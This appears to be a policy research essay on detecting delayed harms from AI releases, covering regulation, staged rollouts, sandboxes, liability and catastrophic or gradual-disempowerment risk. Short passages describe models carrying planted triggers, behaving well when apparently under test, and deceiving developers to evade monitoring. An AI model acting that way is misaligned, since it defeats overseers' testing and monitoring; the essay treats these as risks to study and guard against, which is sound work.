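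The method works because the chatbot can raise a shopper's hopes but cannot change the simulated result. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation contains errors, as long as those errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. This removes the incentive to mislead, but the simulation still needs information about the harm it is meant to predict. In the shopping task, the simulator could check a list of product features. No such list exists for how two years of using an assistant affects someone's judgment, and a simulator trained on past cases would miss a harm that nobody has recorded. Comparability therefore fails here for the same reason it fails for the surrogate index.

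The human study did not test predictions about real life either. Participants shopped to meet requirements that the researchers gave them and learned the outcome in the same session. A stronger test would use simulated users to predict what will happen to real users, then follow the real users for months. Liang and colleagues expect that longer and more complicated chains of cause and effect will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

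### Stopping and continuing

An early sign can be too unreliable to justify continuing a release and still be good enough to justify stopping one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model will cause some late harm. The developer has an early test that gives a warning for 60% of harmful models and 10% of harmless ones. But the harm may come through a new pathway that the test can't detect, in which case harmful models trigger a warning only 10% of the time, just like harmless ones. The table shows the chance of harm after the test.

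| Result of the early test | Test known to work | Even chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40% | 28% |
| No warning | 4.7% | 7.4% |

If the developer would stop at any risk above 25%, a warning is enough to justify stopping in both columns. If the harm is so serious that the developer would continue only at a risk below 5%, passing the test is enough to justify continuing only when the developer knows that the test works. A warning justifies stopping only if it is clearly more common with harmful models than with harmless ones, while a pass justifies continuing only if harmful models rarely pass. Nobody can establish that harmful models rarely pass when the harm works in ways the test does not measure. For example, the heartbeat drugs would have passed a test based on fainting and heart failure.

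Stopping has downsides too, and a bad early sign can be misleading. When Facebook began sending users only relevant notifications, the time they spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A fall in usage is therefore a weak reason to stop. A decline in what people can do unaided is a much better reason, because it is already a harm and could plausibly lead to worse. Growing dependence on a chatbot is also a much better reason. The case for stopping is strongest when a pause would do little damage and the harm would be hard to undo. Expert unease can be enough in such a case. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block releases on such qualitative grounds even when A/B tests look good.

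A developer who wants to continue because early signs are good should be able to show that the same signs gave warning of late harm from similar models, and that they are good among vulnerable users as well as on average. Showing either requires data on late outcomes among people who used earlier models, which is one reason to keep a long-term holdout group. Sigerson and colleagues, whose companies would benefit commercially from a shortcut, conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

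## How should release and monitoring be run while harms may be pending?

A long-term experiment takes years, and developers keep releasing models while it runs. The rules for this period mostly set deadlines for reporting harm that someone has already noticed.

### Deadlines counted in days

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* lists deadlines of fifteen days after the provider becomes aware of an incident, ten if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. But in the example of the stolen customer records, the developer learned of the theft forty months after releasing its assistant, so even if the Act covered coding assistants, the fifteen days would start only then.

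The provider must also find a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 23 September 2025 count indirect causes, which helps cover harms that pass through other people first. Under the draft, an incident is a cause if the harm would definitely or probably not have happened without it.

That test can miss every case of a common harm. Suppose 300 of 10,000 people would become depressed anyway, and a system raises the number to 450. The system caused a third of the cases, but nobody can tell which ones. Any one of the 450 would probably have become depressed without the system, so a provider that reads the test strictly would have no incident to report, even though its system harmed 150 people.

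Article 72 comes closer to requiring providers to search for harm. Its original text, reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers*, requires them to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. A provider could probably comply by tracking error rates. The article does not expressly require anyone to follow the people who used the system, who may come to harm only after the company has retired it.

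Few providers seem to owe either duty yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus kept the original start date of 2 August 2026 for both articles but delayed the rules that define a system as high-risk to December 2027 or August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duties as already in force for AI in some regulated products, but it is unclear whom they bind before the definition applies. Because of the exemption for older systems, slow harm from today's hiring software may never fall under either article.

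The omnibus also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, and it could still use that guidance to recommend following people for longer than a product's life. The Commission's AI Office supervises, among other things, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can fine such a company only until five years after an infringement ends.

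American state laws focus on sudden, large harms. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the US think tank FPF, most types of incident count only if they involve actual harm, such as death or injury, although a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count. Both laws define catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident, so a harm that reaches 100,000 people one at a time over three years would not meet the definition.

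The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from 2026, leaves out the single-incident condition, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals in Congress that would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator to oversee evaluations of advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three bills centre on testing models, and such testing cannot reveal an injury that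 takes a year to form in a user.

### Company waiting periods

After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company calls the waiting period an experiment. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

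Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could lengthen. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day waiting period would postpone it by about two weeks if companies kept up the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

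These waits may slow the process in which AI improves AI, as intended, but they are far too short to reveal slow harm. If the delay before a harm appears is exponentially distributed with a mean of two years, about 2% of cases would appear within 14 days and 12% within 90. Both figures would be lower if people were not using the model during the wait.

| Rule or practice | What sets it off | Time allowed | Must anyone look for slow harm? |
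|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a likely causal link | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Putting a high-risk system on the market | The system's lifetime | Not expressly |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |
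| Anthropic's experiment | Training a model that advances the frontier | 14 days | No |

### Who should look

A harm can go unreported for years because no single case looks like an incident. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes the case of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals could get the model through the same patient-records supplier. Wong and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. On a standard accuracy scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, while its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

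Doctors miss sepsis without software too, so no one would have seen a missed case as a failure of the model. The weakness became visible only when outsiders compared thousands of predictions with patients' outcomes. The same article distinguishes surveillance that responds to events, such as complaints, from surveillance that tracks indicators routinely. Reporting laws rely on events, but slow, common harms need routine tracking, preferably by someone other than the developer.

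### Release in stages

A developer can limit the damage from an undiscovered harm by limiting how many people have an unresolved exposure at any time. Suppose n people have completed follow-up and none has come to harm. With 95% confidence, the true risk is then below about 3/n. If the developer will accept at most H cases in the next stage, the number of new people it may admit, U, must satisfy

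U × 3/n ≤ H, so U ≤ H × n/3

For H = 30, each stage can be ten times as large as the one before. A developer that starts with 3,000 people can expand to 30,000, then 300,000, 3 million and 30 million. That takes four waits, or eight years if the harm can take two years to appear. The first 3,000 need a separate justification, because no one has completed follow-up before they start.

The evidence for such limits comes mostly from simulations and theory. Pausing recruitment made simulated drug trials much safer with little loss of accuracy. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), who show that a quantity limit that changes over time is a robust choice when a regulator does not know how firms learn.

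As with partial follow-up in drug trials, the main objection is that the developer has to know how long the harm takes to appear. The limit also works poorly for harms that occur only at scale, such as the crash in the trading example. The developer would learn nothing about the risk of that crash from a stage of 30,000 people in which no harm appeared.

### Approval that depends on later studies

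A regulator can instead allow release on condition that the company studies long-term effects afterwards. The FDA has tried this through accelerated approval, the programme that covered the 52 cancer drugs in the study by Mooghali and colleagues. The agency approves a drug based on a surrogate outcome, and the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

Companies often finish confirmatory trials late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals, of which 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date. These trials test whether a drug works, not whether it causes slow harm, but the delays show how companies behave once they have permission to sell.

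Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows how hard it can be to reverse an approval. The FDA approved it in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Recruiting for the trial caused part of the delay. Few American women wanted to risk a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug, so the researchers enrolled most participants abroad.

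An AI developer would face the same problem sooner, because anyone can sign up for a chatbot in a minute. The comparison group therefore has to exist before release. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI regulator could copy that rule and have permission expire on a fixed date unless the results arrive. Withdrawing the product would still be difficult if millions of people relied on it by then. Of the three bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act would suit these conditions best, since it would already require approval.

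### Sandbox tests

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator can release a system immediately or first test it in a sandbox with a limited group, then decide whether to release it more widely or withdraw it. They prove that this approach does as well as an ideal planner could, even though the regulator cannot see what the developer believes about the risks. A tax on harm does not do as well, because an optimistic developer expects to pay too little.

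Britain's financial regulator introduced sandboxes in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an AI example of this approach. Under the AI Act, every EU country should have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

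A sandbox gives useful information about slow harm only if it lasts long enough, and length plays no part in this model. The chance that a test produces information is

π = (μ/κ)^α

where μ is the number of people in the test, κ is the number that makes information certain, and α, which is below 1, describes how quickly information grows with numbers. If α is 0.5, a test with a quarter of κ has a 50% chance of producing information, whether it runs for a week or two years.

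The model also assumes that early harm equals long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so early readings are too high about as often as they are too low. With delayed harm, early readings are mostly too low. If a fifth of the eventual harm appears during the test, the average reading is a fifth of the true total. A regulator who knew that fraction could multiply the reading by five, but nobody knows the fraction for a new kind of harm, and multiplying doesn't help if no harm can appear during the test.

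Guerreiro and colleagues recognise that some uncertainty remains after the test. Their two-step rule seems good for quick effects, such as fraud or bad financial advice. When effects are slow, though, the second decision would have to be provisional, and the people from the sandbox would have to stay under observation long after the public has access.

### Liability that outlasts the latency

A company might take slow harm more seriously if victims could sue whenever the harm appeared. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the company was negligent. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for the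 victim to sue in time.

Twenty-five years would be just long enough to cover most of the DES cancers, but too short for a typical mesothelioma. The longer limit also applies only to personal injury, which includes medically recognised psychological harm. Depression might therefore qualify, but a pupil who never learned to write well would probably have no claim.

Proof is a larger obstacle than time. When a harm is as common as depression, a victim cannot easily show that the system was the more likely cause. The directive lets courts presume a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant must still show that the link is likely. A developer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. Developers might well use this defence against the first victims of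 a slow, previously unknown harm.

Distant lawsuits may also have little effect on decisions made today. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats a million euros of damages in twenty years as about €149,000 now. The company may even have closed by then. Insurance could help, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. Their argument against taxes applies to liability too, since a developer that sincerely believes its product is safe expects to pay nothing. Liability is therefore better for compensating victims than for replacing follow-up. It gives developers a reason to keep records, but fear of lawsuits may also discourage them from collecting evidence against themselves.

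### An illustrative release plan

The plan below is an illustration with invented numbers. A company wants to give its assistant a memory of each user's personal conversations that lasts for years. Its advisers worry that this memory may lead to depression. They suppose that 2% of adults newly develop depression each year and that memory might double this rate after nine months of use.

The company recruits 20,000 adult volunteers and gives half of them, chosen by lottery, an assistant with memory. The other half use the same assistant without memory. Both groups get every model update on the same day, so the updates do not distort the comparison. An outside team contacts everyone every three months, including people who have stopped using the assistant.

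The company requires that no stage could plausibly cause more than 1,000 extra cases of depression within 18 months. After each stage, the outside team calculates the highest excess rate of depression that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. The number of people in the next stage is 1,000 divided by that rate. The table assumes that the groups with and without memory turn out to have equal rates of depression, and that 30% of participants drop out within 18 months.

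| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in month | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| New users with memory | 10,000 | 200,000 | 560,000 |
| People followed in each group | 10,000 | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Highest plausible excess when the stage starts (percentage points) | 5, by expert judgment | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Extra cases that excess would cause | 500 | About 950 | About 1,000 |
| Excess after 12 months of use that suspends memory (percentage points) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

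After 12 months of use in stage 1, the team checks whether depression is at least 0.3 percentage points more common in the group with memory than in the group without it. If so, the company turns memory off for everyone and keeps following both groups. If 20% of users have dropped out by then, this check would catch the feared harm about 80% of the time and suspend a harmless feature about 9% of the time. The company accepts this false alarm rate because turning off a feature for 10,000 people is a small loss. In stage 2, larger groups allow a stricter check, which would catch a harm half as large 88% of the time and suspend a harmless feature about 3% of the time.

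If a result is poor but falls short of the threshold for suspension, the company makes the next stage smaller. For example, if the excess after 18 months is 0.5 points, the highest plausible excess is about 1 point, and stage 2 shrinks from 200,000 people to about 100,000. If the data show a clear excess, the company does not start the next stage. It also stops admitting new users the day outside doctors judge that the assistant probably contributed to a death, and resumes only if those doctors agree.

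The first 20,000 people keep their assigned version for 36 months, because the harm might start later than the advisers expect. Suppose it starts in month 24. Stage 1 would show no harm after 18 months, and the company would wrongly admit 200,000 more people. But 8% of the first users with memory would have become depressed by month 36, compared with 6% of those without it. The team would almost certainly see the difference, even if only 5,000 people remained in each group. The stage 2 users would then be in their eighteenth month, six months before their risk rose. Turning memory off might still protect them, unless the harm was already developing.

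The company records each user's start date, model versions, weekly hours of use and whether memory was on. It keeps these records, along with the weights and hidden instructions of every version, for 25 years to match the longest liability period. An independent archive holds a copy in case the company fails. Only volunteers' conversations are stored. The outside team also interviews partners or close friends of 2,000 people in each group, because those partners and friends may be affected without using the assistant.

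After three years and two clean stages, the limit of 1,000 cases still allows only 560,000 new users. For common harms, quadrupling the number of participants only halves the uncertainty, so the permitted stages grow slowly. A company that wants 50 million users at that point would have to drop the fixed limit. An excess of 0.18 percentage points, which the data could not rule out, would mean about 88,000 extra cases of depression among 50 million people. Follow-up can only show how large the excess might be, not whether the benefits justify risking it.

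The plan would also miss harms much rarer than depression, and the volunteers may be healthier than later users.

### What waiting costs

This plan keeps memory from most people for at least three years, even if it is harmless and useful. Delaying a medical system that long could lead to deaths. Amodei makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later.

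The plan should be compared with an immediate release that has good monitoring. Suppose the company gives memory to 50 million people at once and withholds it from 50,000 randomly chosen users. If memory doubles the rate of depression after nine months, the company would easily notice by month 12, when about 250,000 extra people had become depressed. If there is a 10% chance that the harm is real, the expected number of extra cases is 25,000. Waiting three years would forgo about 140 million user-years of memory in expectation, or about 5,600 user-years for every case prevented. If people value memory at $10 a year, that is $56,000 per case, which many would accept. If they value it at $100 a year, it is $560,000 per case, and the argument for waiting is weak.

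These figures assume that the harm stops when the company turns memory off. If users' risk stayed doubled for another five years, the immediate release would cause about 525,000 expected cases. The number of user-years lost by waiting would fall to about 270 per case, worth $27,000 even at the higher value. As in the economic models of adoption, whether people can recover matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, and it is among the things a company is least likely to know before release.

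Competition can limit how much harm a delay prevents. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An 18-month stage is longer than either lead. If four-fifths of the people who want memory get it from a competitor instead, one company's delay prevents at most a fifth of the harm. The competitor may also keep no comparison group, in which case everyone learns less.

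A company that delays one feature, though, can keep training and releasing other products. It loses users and revenue, but it does not necessarily fall behind technically, as it would if it delayed training. That makes staged release easier for a company to sustain alone than a pause in development.

People disagree about how much one country can do to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he proposes laws that would slow American companies together. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. That dispute concerns the most capable future systems, but a rule on how companies introduce features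 such as memory could work within one country's market, because a regulator can apply it to every company that sells there, including foreign ones.

Even a company that refuses to wait can keep a holdout, which in the example is only 0.1% of users. The holdout would not prevent the first 250,000 cases, but without it the company might not realise that it had caused them.

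## What if the delayed harm is catastrophic or cannot be undone?

The release plan in the previous section allowed each stage to cause up to 1,000 extra cases of depression. Nobody would set a similar allowance for a harm that could kill millions of people or leave a society permanently unable to govern itself. Monitors who wait for cases of such a harm will detect it too late to prevent it.

### Where counting cases fails

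Years without a catastrophe rule out very little when the event could happen only once. Ten such years rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 26%. Ruling out an annual risk above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. By the same calculation, a developer releasing a system in stages that will accept only a 1 in 1,000 chance of even one case can add just one new user for every 3,000 who have completed follow-up without harm.

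Counting cases also fails when a system reaches everyone at once. If a new ranking algorithm reaches a billion people on the same day and harms one in 10,000 of them exactly two years later, all 100,000 cases appear together. Had a million people received it a year earlier, their 100 cases would have appeared a year before anyone else was harmed. Some harms have no individual cases to count. If a payment system or an election fails for a whole country, there is only one observation and no unaffected group to compare it with.

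A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall or repair the copies people download, so it may be unable to stop a harm even after finding it. Users can retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and a licence that forbids this is hard to enforce if the developer cannot identify them. An old copy may also become more dangerous as people find better ways to prompt it and connect it to new tools, so a test on release day gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

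A developer can keep the decision reversible at first by offering the model only on its own servers. A year of hosted use could reveal some of the slow-developing harms among the first users, but not harms that occur only after someone removes the safeguards.

A fault may also lie dormant until conditions change. Someone may have planted a behaviour triggered by a particular phrase or date, or a model may have learned to behave well whenever it appears to be under test. In both cases a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because how often the system has met the triggering condition matters more than how long it has been in use. A developer might think there is a 10% chance that its payment software would fail in a banking panic. If there has been no panic, the chance is still 10% after a billion ordinary payments. If the developer doesn't know the trigger but thinks it has a 5% chance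 of occurring each year, five years without a failure lower the estimate only to 7.9%.

### Collapse by accumulation

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an *accumulative* one. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a further shock that it could once have absorbed causes an irrecoverable collapse.

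Her account has four steps. A disturbance begins, such as an error in one model. It spreads to the systems that depend on that model, and it grows as those systems build on one another's mistakes or overload one another. Finally, it pushes the whole network past a threshold. She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated documents and videos have become so convincing that people cannot verify what they see, and hijacked household devices attack power grids. Surveillance makes citizens censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

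Researchers could measure each of these developments long before a collapse. But Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, and the time axis in her diagram has no units. Researchers could therefore record every development and still not know whether collapse was two or fifty years away.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a society would be unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. The objection is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram allows for temporary recoveries and whose scenario includes citizens who resist surveillance. But their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely, which supports Jedlička's point.

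The disagreement is over whether societies repair damage faster than AI causes it. One could test this by measuring how long power grids, courts or banks take to recover from each AI-related failure. Steadily longer recoveries would support the accumulative hypothesis, and stable or shorter ones would count against it.

Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe, because he expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. He gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Publishing warning signs can be risky for the same reason, since an alarming figure about public trust in banks may help destroy that trust.

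### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power slowly, without a final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that none of these systems can run without human work. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers has a motive to educate its citizens and listen to them.

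AI could remove that motive step by step. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. Wages then make up less of the economy, so consumers have less influence over what it produces. States come to rely on taxes on AI profits and depend less on their citizens' support. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes each earlier step harder to reverse. Eventually people can no longer influence what happens to them, and may be unable to secure food or land.

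The clearest sign to watch is the share of national income that goes to workers, which in the United States has stayed at about 60% for more than a century. Other signs that follow from the account are how many hiring and investment decisions people still make and how much of a state's revenue comes from wages. Growth figures would be a poor guide because the economy could boom throughout. Wages could also be misleading, since in a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

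*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that wages may disappear but that humanity as a whole would not lose control. Humans would still own the capital and receive the income from it, and they could tax anything that AI systems earned. With truthful AI advisers, the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would see the danger and agree to avoid it. Power would therefore probably end up with a small group of humans, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The critique's rough guess is that the disempowerment of everyone, with well-aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

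*Also very rough response*, a discussion in which some of the paper's authors reply, argues that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People who lose their savings today can still earn a wage, but they could not if wages disappeared. People can also keep formal power after losing real influence. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter replied that British kings lost their power through civil war and the threat of revolution, which looks more like a sudden takeover than a quiet, gradual loss of control.

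The authors also doubt that elites would coordinate, since there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of them says that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to stop an arms race between their owners. That author is unsure whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

The critique's most important claim for monitoring is that a gradual harm leaves time to understand it and respond, so most of the work can wait. This is true only if people can finish responding before they lose the power to do so. Britain took 33 years after the first inspector's report on asbestos to introduce dust controls, even though asbestos did not weaken Parliament. Gradual disempowerment would weaken the voters, workers and officials who have to respond to it.

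The critique agrees that these pressures could concentrate power in a few hands without anyone deliberately seizing it. Most people would find that concentration of power nearly as hard to undo as the loss of all human control. A fall in workers' share of income would be an early sign of both.

### Would a cap on early steps help?

If nobody can wait for evidence, a government might limit how far a technology spreads at first. This is one version of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that uncertainty about a grave and irreversible harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. The economists Louise Guillouet and David Martimort have studied such limits in a series of papers on environmental risk. Their models are not about AI, but they have a familiar structure in which activity adds to a stock, and once the stock passes an unseen threshold, a catastrophe may strike at any time. The planner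 in their models cannot reduce the stock, unlike the one in Liski and Salanié's model.

The history of the stock matters as well as its size. Guillouet and Martimort (2026) explain in a revised version of *Acting in the Darkness* that survival is informative if the stock reached its present level long ago, but almost uninformative if it rose sharply last month. Suppose two AI systems with clean records each handle a tenth of a market. Growing to that size carried a 10% chance of making a crash inevitable, and a crash would take two years to arrive on average. The chance that a crash is on its way is now 1.5% for the first system, which reached that size four years ago, and 9.6% for the second, which reached it last month. An official who saw only their market shares and clean records could not tell which system was riskier.

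In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (2026), Guillouet and Martimort model a succession of officials who see only the current stock. The threshold is either zero, meaning the danger has existed from the start, or a known higher level. Each new official starts with the same probability p that the threshold is zero, ignoring the years without a catastrophe before they took office. Suppose p is 30% and the danger, if present, has a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe if one hasn't already happened. Ten years without a catastrophe should lower the probability to about 13%, but the next official still starts at 30%.

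Surprisingly, this pessimism makes officials reckless. Once the stock has passed the threshold, further activity adds no danger in the model, so an official who thinks that has probably happened sees less reason to hold back. (This resembles the fatalism described earlier.) Guillouet and Martimort show that a temporary cap can then improve welfare. At the start, the best cap is

cap = a − k × (p − q)/(1 − p)

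where a is the level of activity that officials would choose, q is society's better estimate of the chance that the threshold is at zero, and k measures how quickly a larger stock erodes the value of possibly still being below the threshold. If p equals q, the formula calls for no cap. If officials are too optimistic, so that p is below q, it may call for a minimum level of activity instead.

The proof covers only caps that last an instant, and only when the higher threshold is either very close or very far away. It gives the direction of the gain but not its size.

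An earlier version of the research, *Acting in the Darkness* (2024), reached the opposite conclusion about officials. Guillouet and Martimort assume there that each official sees the stock but not whether predecessors departed from the expected path. Such officials are too cautious, and their caution sustains itself because low activity keeps them confident that the threshold has not been crossed. Simulations suggested that the welfare loss was small.

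That small loss comes from excessive caution, so it does not show that society can do without a cap on reckless officials. But if officials who lack the full history are already too cautious, there is no recklessness for a cap to correct. Guillouet and Martimort (2022), in a still earlier version, found that permanently committing to a rule based only on the stock keeps activity too low. The case for a cap on AI therefore depends on how its regulators actually behave, which these models assume and do not test.

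The 2026 work on institutions also suggests that agencies would need blunt caps less if they kept their knowledge when officials change. For AI, that would mean keeping dated records of how widely each system had spread and what happened afterwards.

### What can replace waiting for cases?

Four kinds of protection work without a count of victims. The table compares them in the three situations where counting fails.

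| Protection | The first case is unacceptable | Everyone is exposed at once | The exposure cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on scale | Help if damage grows with use, but not if one copy is enough | Prevent the situation | Must come before release |
| Ability to reverse | Helps only if a warning comes first | Works if an older system can take over | Already lost |
| Tracking precursors | The main source of warning | Works from trends over time | Can prompt defences but not a recall |
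| Human skills and fallback systems | Reduce the damage | Work if enough people keep practising | Still work |

Precursors are useful because they are common enough to count. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails independently in 1% of incidents. In 100,000 incidents, one safeguard would fail in about 2,900, two would fail in about 30, and there would most likely be no catastrophe. An investigator could estimate the risk of catastrophe from these smaller failures. But if one AI model runs all three safeguards and has a blind spot that disables them together once in 10,000 incidents, the true risk is about 100 times higher than the estimate, while the number of single failures hardly changes. Using different systems for different safeguards makes the safeguards stronger and the estimate more reliable.

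A company can lose the ability to reverse an AI deployment without anyone deciding to give it up. It may keep its old software but lose the staff who understand it, or its customers may rebuild their own products around the new system. Regular drills would reveal these problems. For example, a bank could run without its AI system for one day every three months and record what broke and how long recovery took.

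Human skills need the same attention. Suppose a grid operator has 100 people who can run the network by hand and needs at least 40 in an emergency, but a tenth of those remaining retire or forget how each year. The number drops below 40 in the ninth year, though the emergency plan may look the same. Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure that would speed up this loss. If people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and firms have less reason to train them, even before the AI can do it well enough.

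Limits on scale are the simplest protection to enforce, but they are the hardest to set because nobody knows what scale is safe. Limiting any one trading model's market share would reduce the risk of the crash described earlier, unless rival models had learned to sell at the same moment. Limits on scale would not prevent harm that takes only one copy of a model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

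### How does a precautionary rule end?

Precaution without evidence can block large benefits. Martimort and Guillouet (2020) review the common objections to precaution in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, though they defend temporary caps in some circumstances. Preventing one risk can increase another, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more fossil fuel. A rule may also remain in force after the knowledge behind it is out of date. Austria banned nuclear power in 1978, before greenhouse gases had become a strong public concern, and a ban written into a constitution can be very hard to overturn.

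Catastrophic risk strengthens this objection. A cap that costs $10 billion a year for three years is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.3 percentage points. The same calculation could justify a cap on almost anything, because no record of cases can show that the reduction is smaller.

One answer is for the rule to state when it ends. Martimort and Guillouet define precaution as a cap that lasts for a fixed period, and cite Switzerland's 2017 vote to ban genetically modified crops for four years. A government can renew the cap when it expires, so the rule should also state what evidence would lift it. That evidence has to come from things people can test within the period, because the absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence until thousands of years had passed.

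For instance, a regulator could limit a trading model to 10% of a market for three years. It would then raise the limit to 20% if firms had switched the model off within an hour in every drill, human traders had handled the extra volume, and the safeguards had not failed together more often than chance would predict. Passing these tests would show that people could probably notice trouble and stop it at the next level of use, but it would not prove the model safe.

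Someone still has to decide what happens if the evidence is unclear on the expiry date. If the cap lapses unless the regulator can show danger, it will end before any harm that takes more than three years to appear. If it stays until the developer can show safety, it may never end. The default could depend on whether the next step is reversible. A limit on a hosted system, which its developer can still switch off, could lapse, while a limit on publishing weights could stay until the developer passes the stated tests. Each time the regulator renews a limit, it should have to publish which test the developer failed and what result would have passed.
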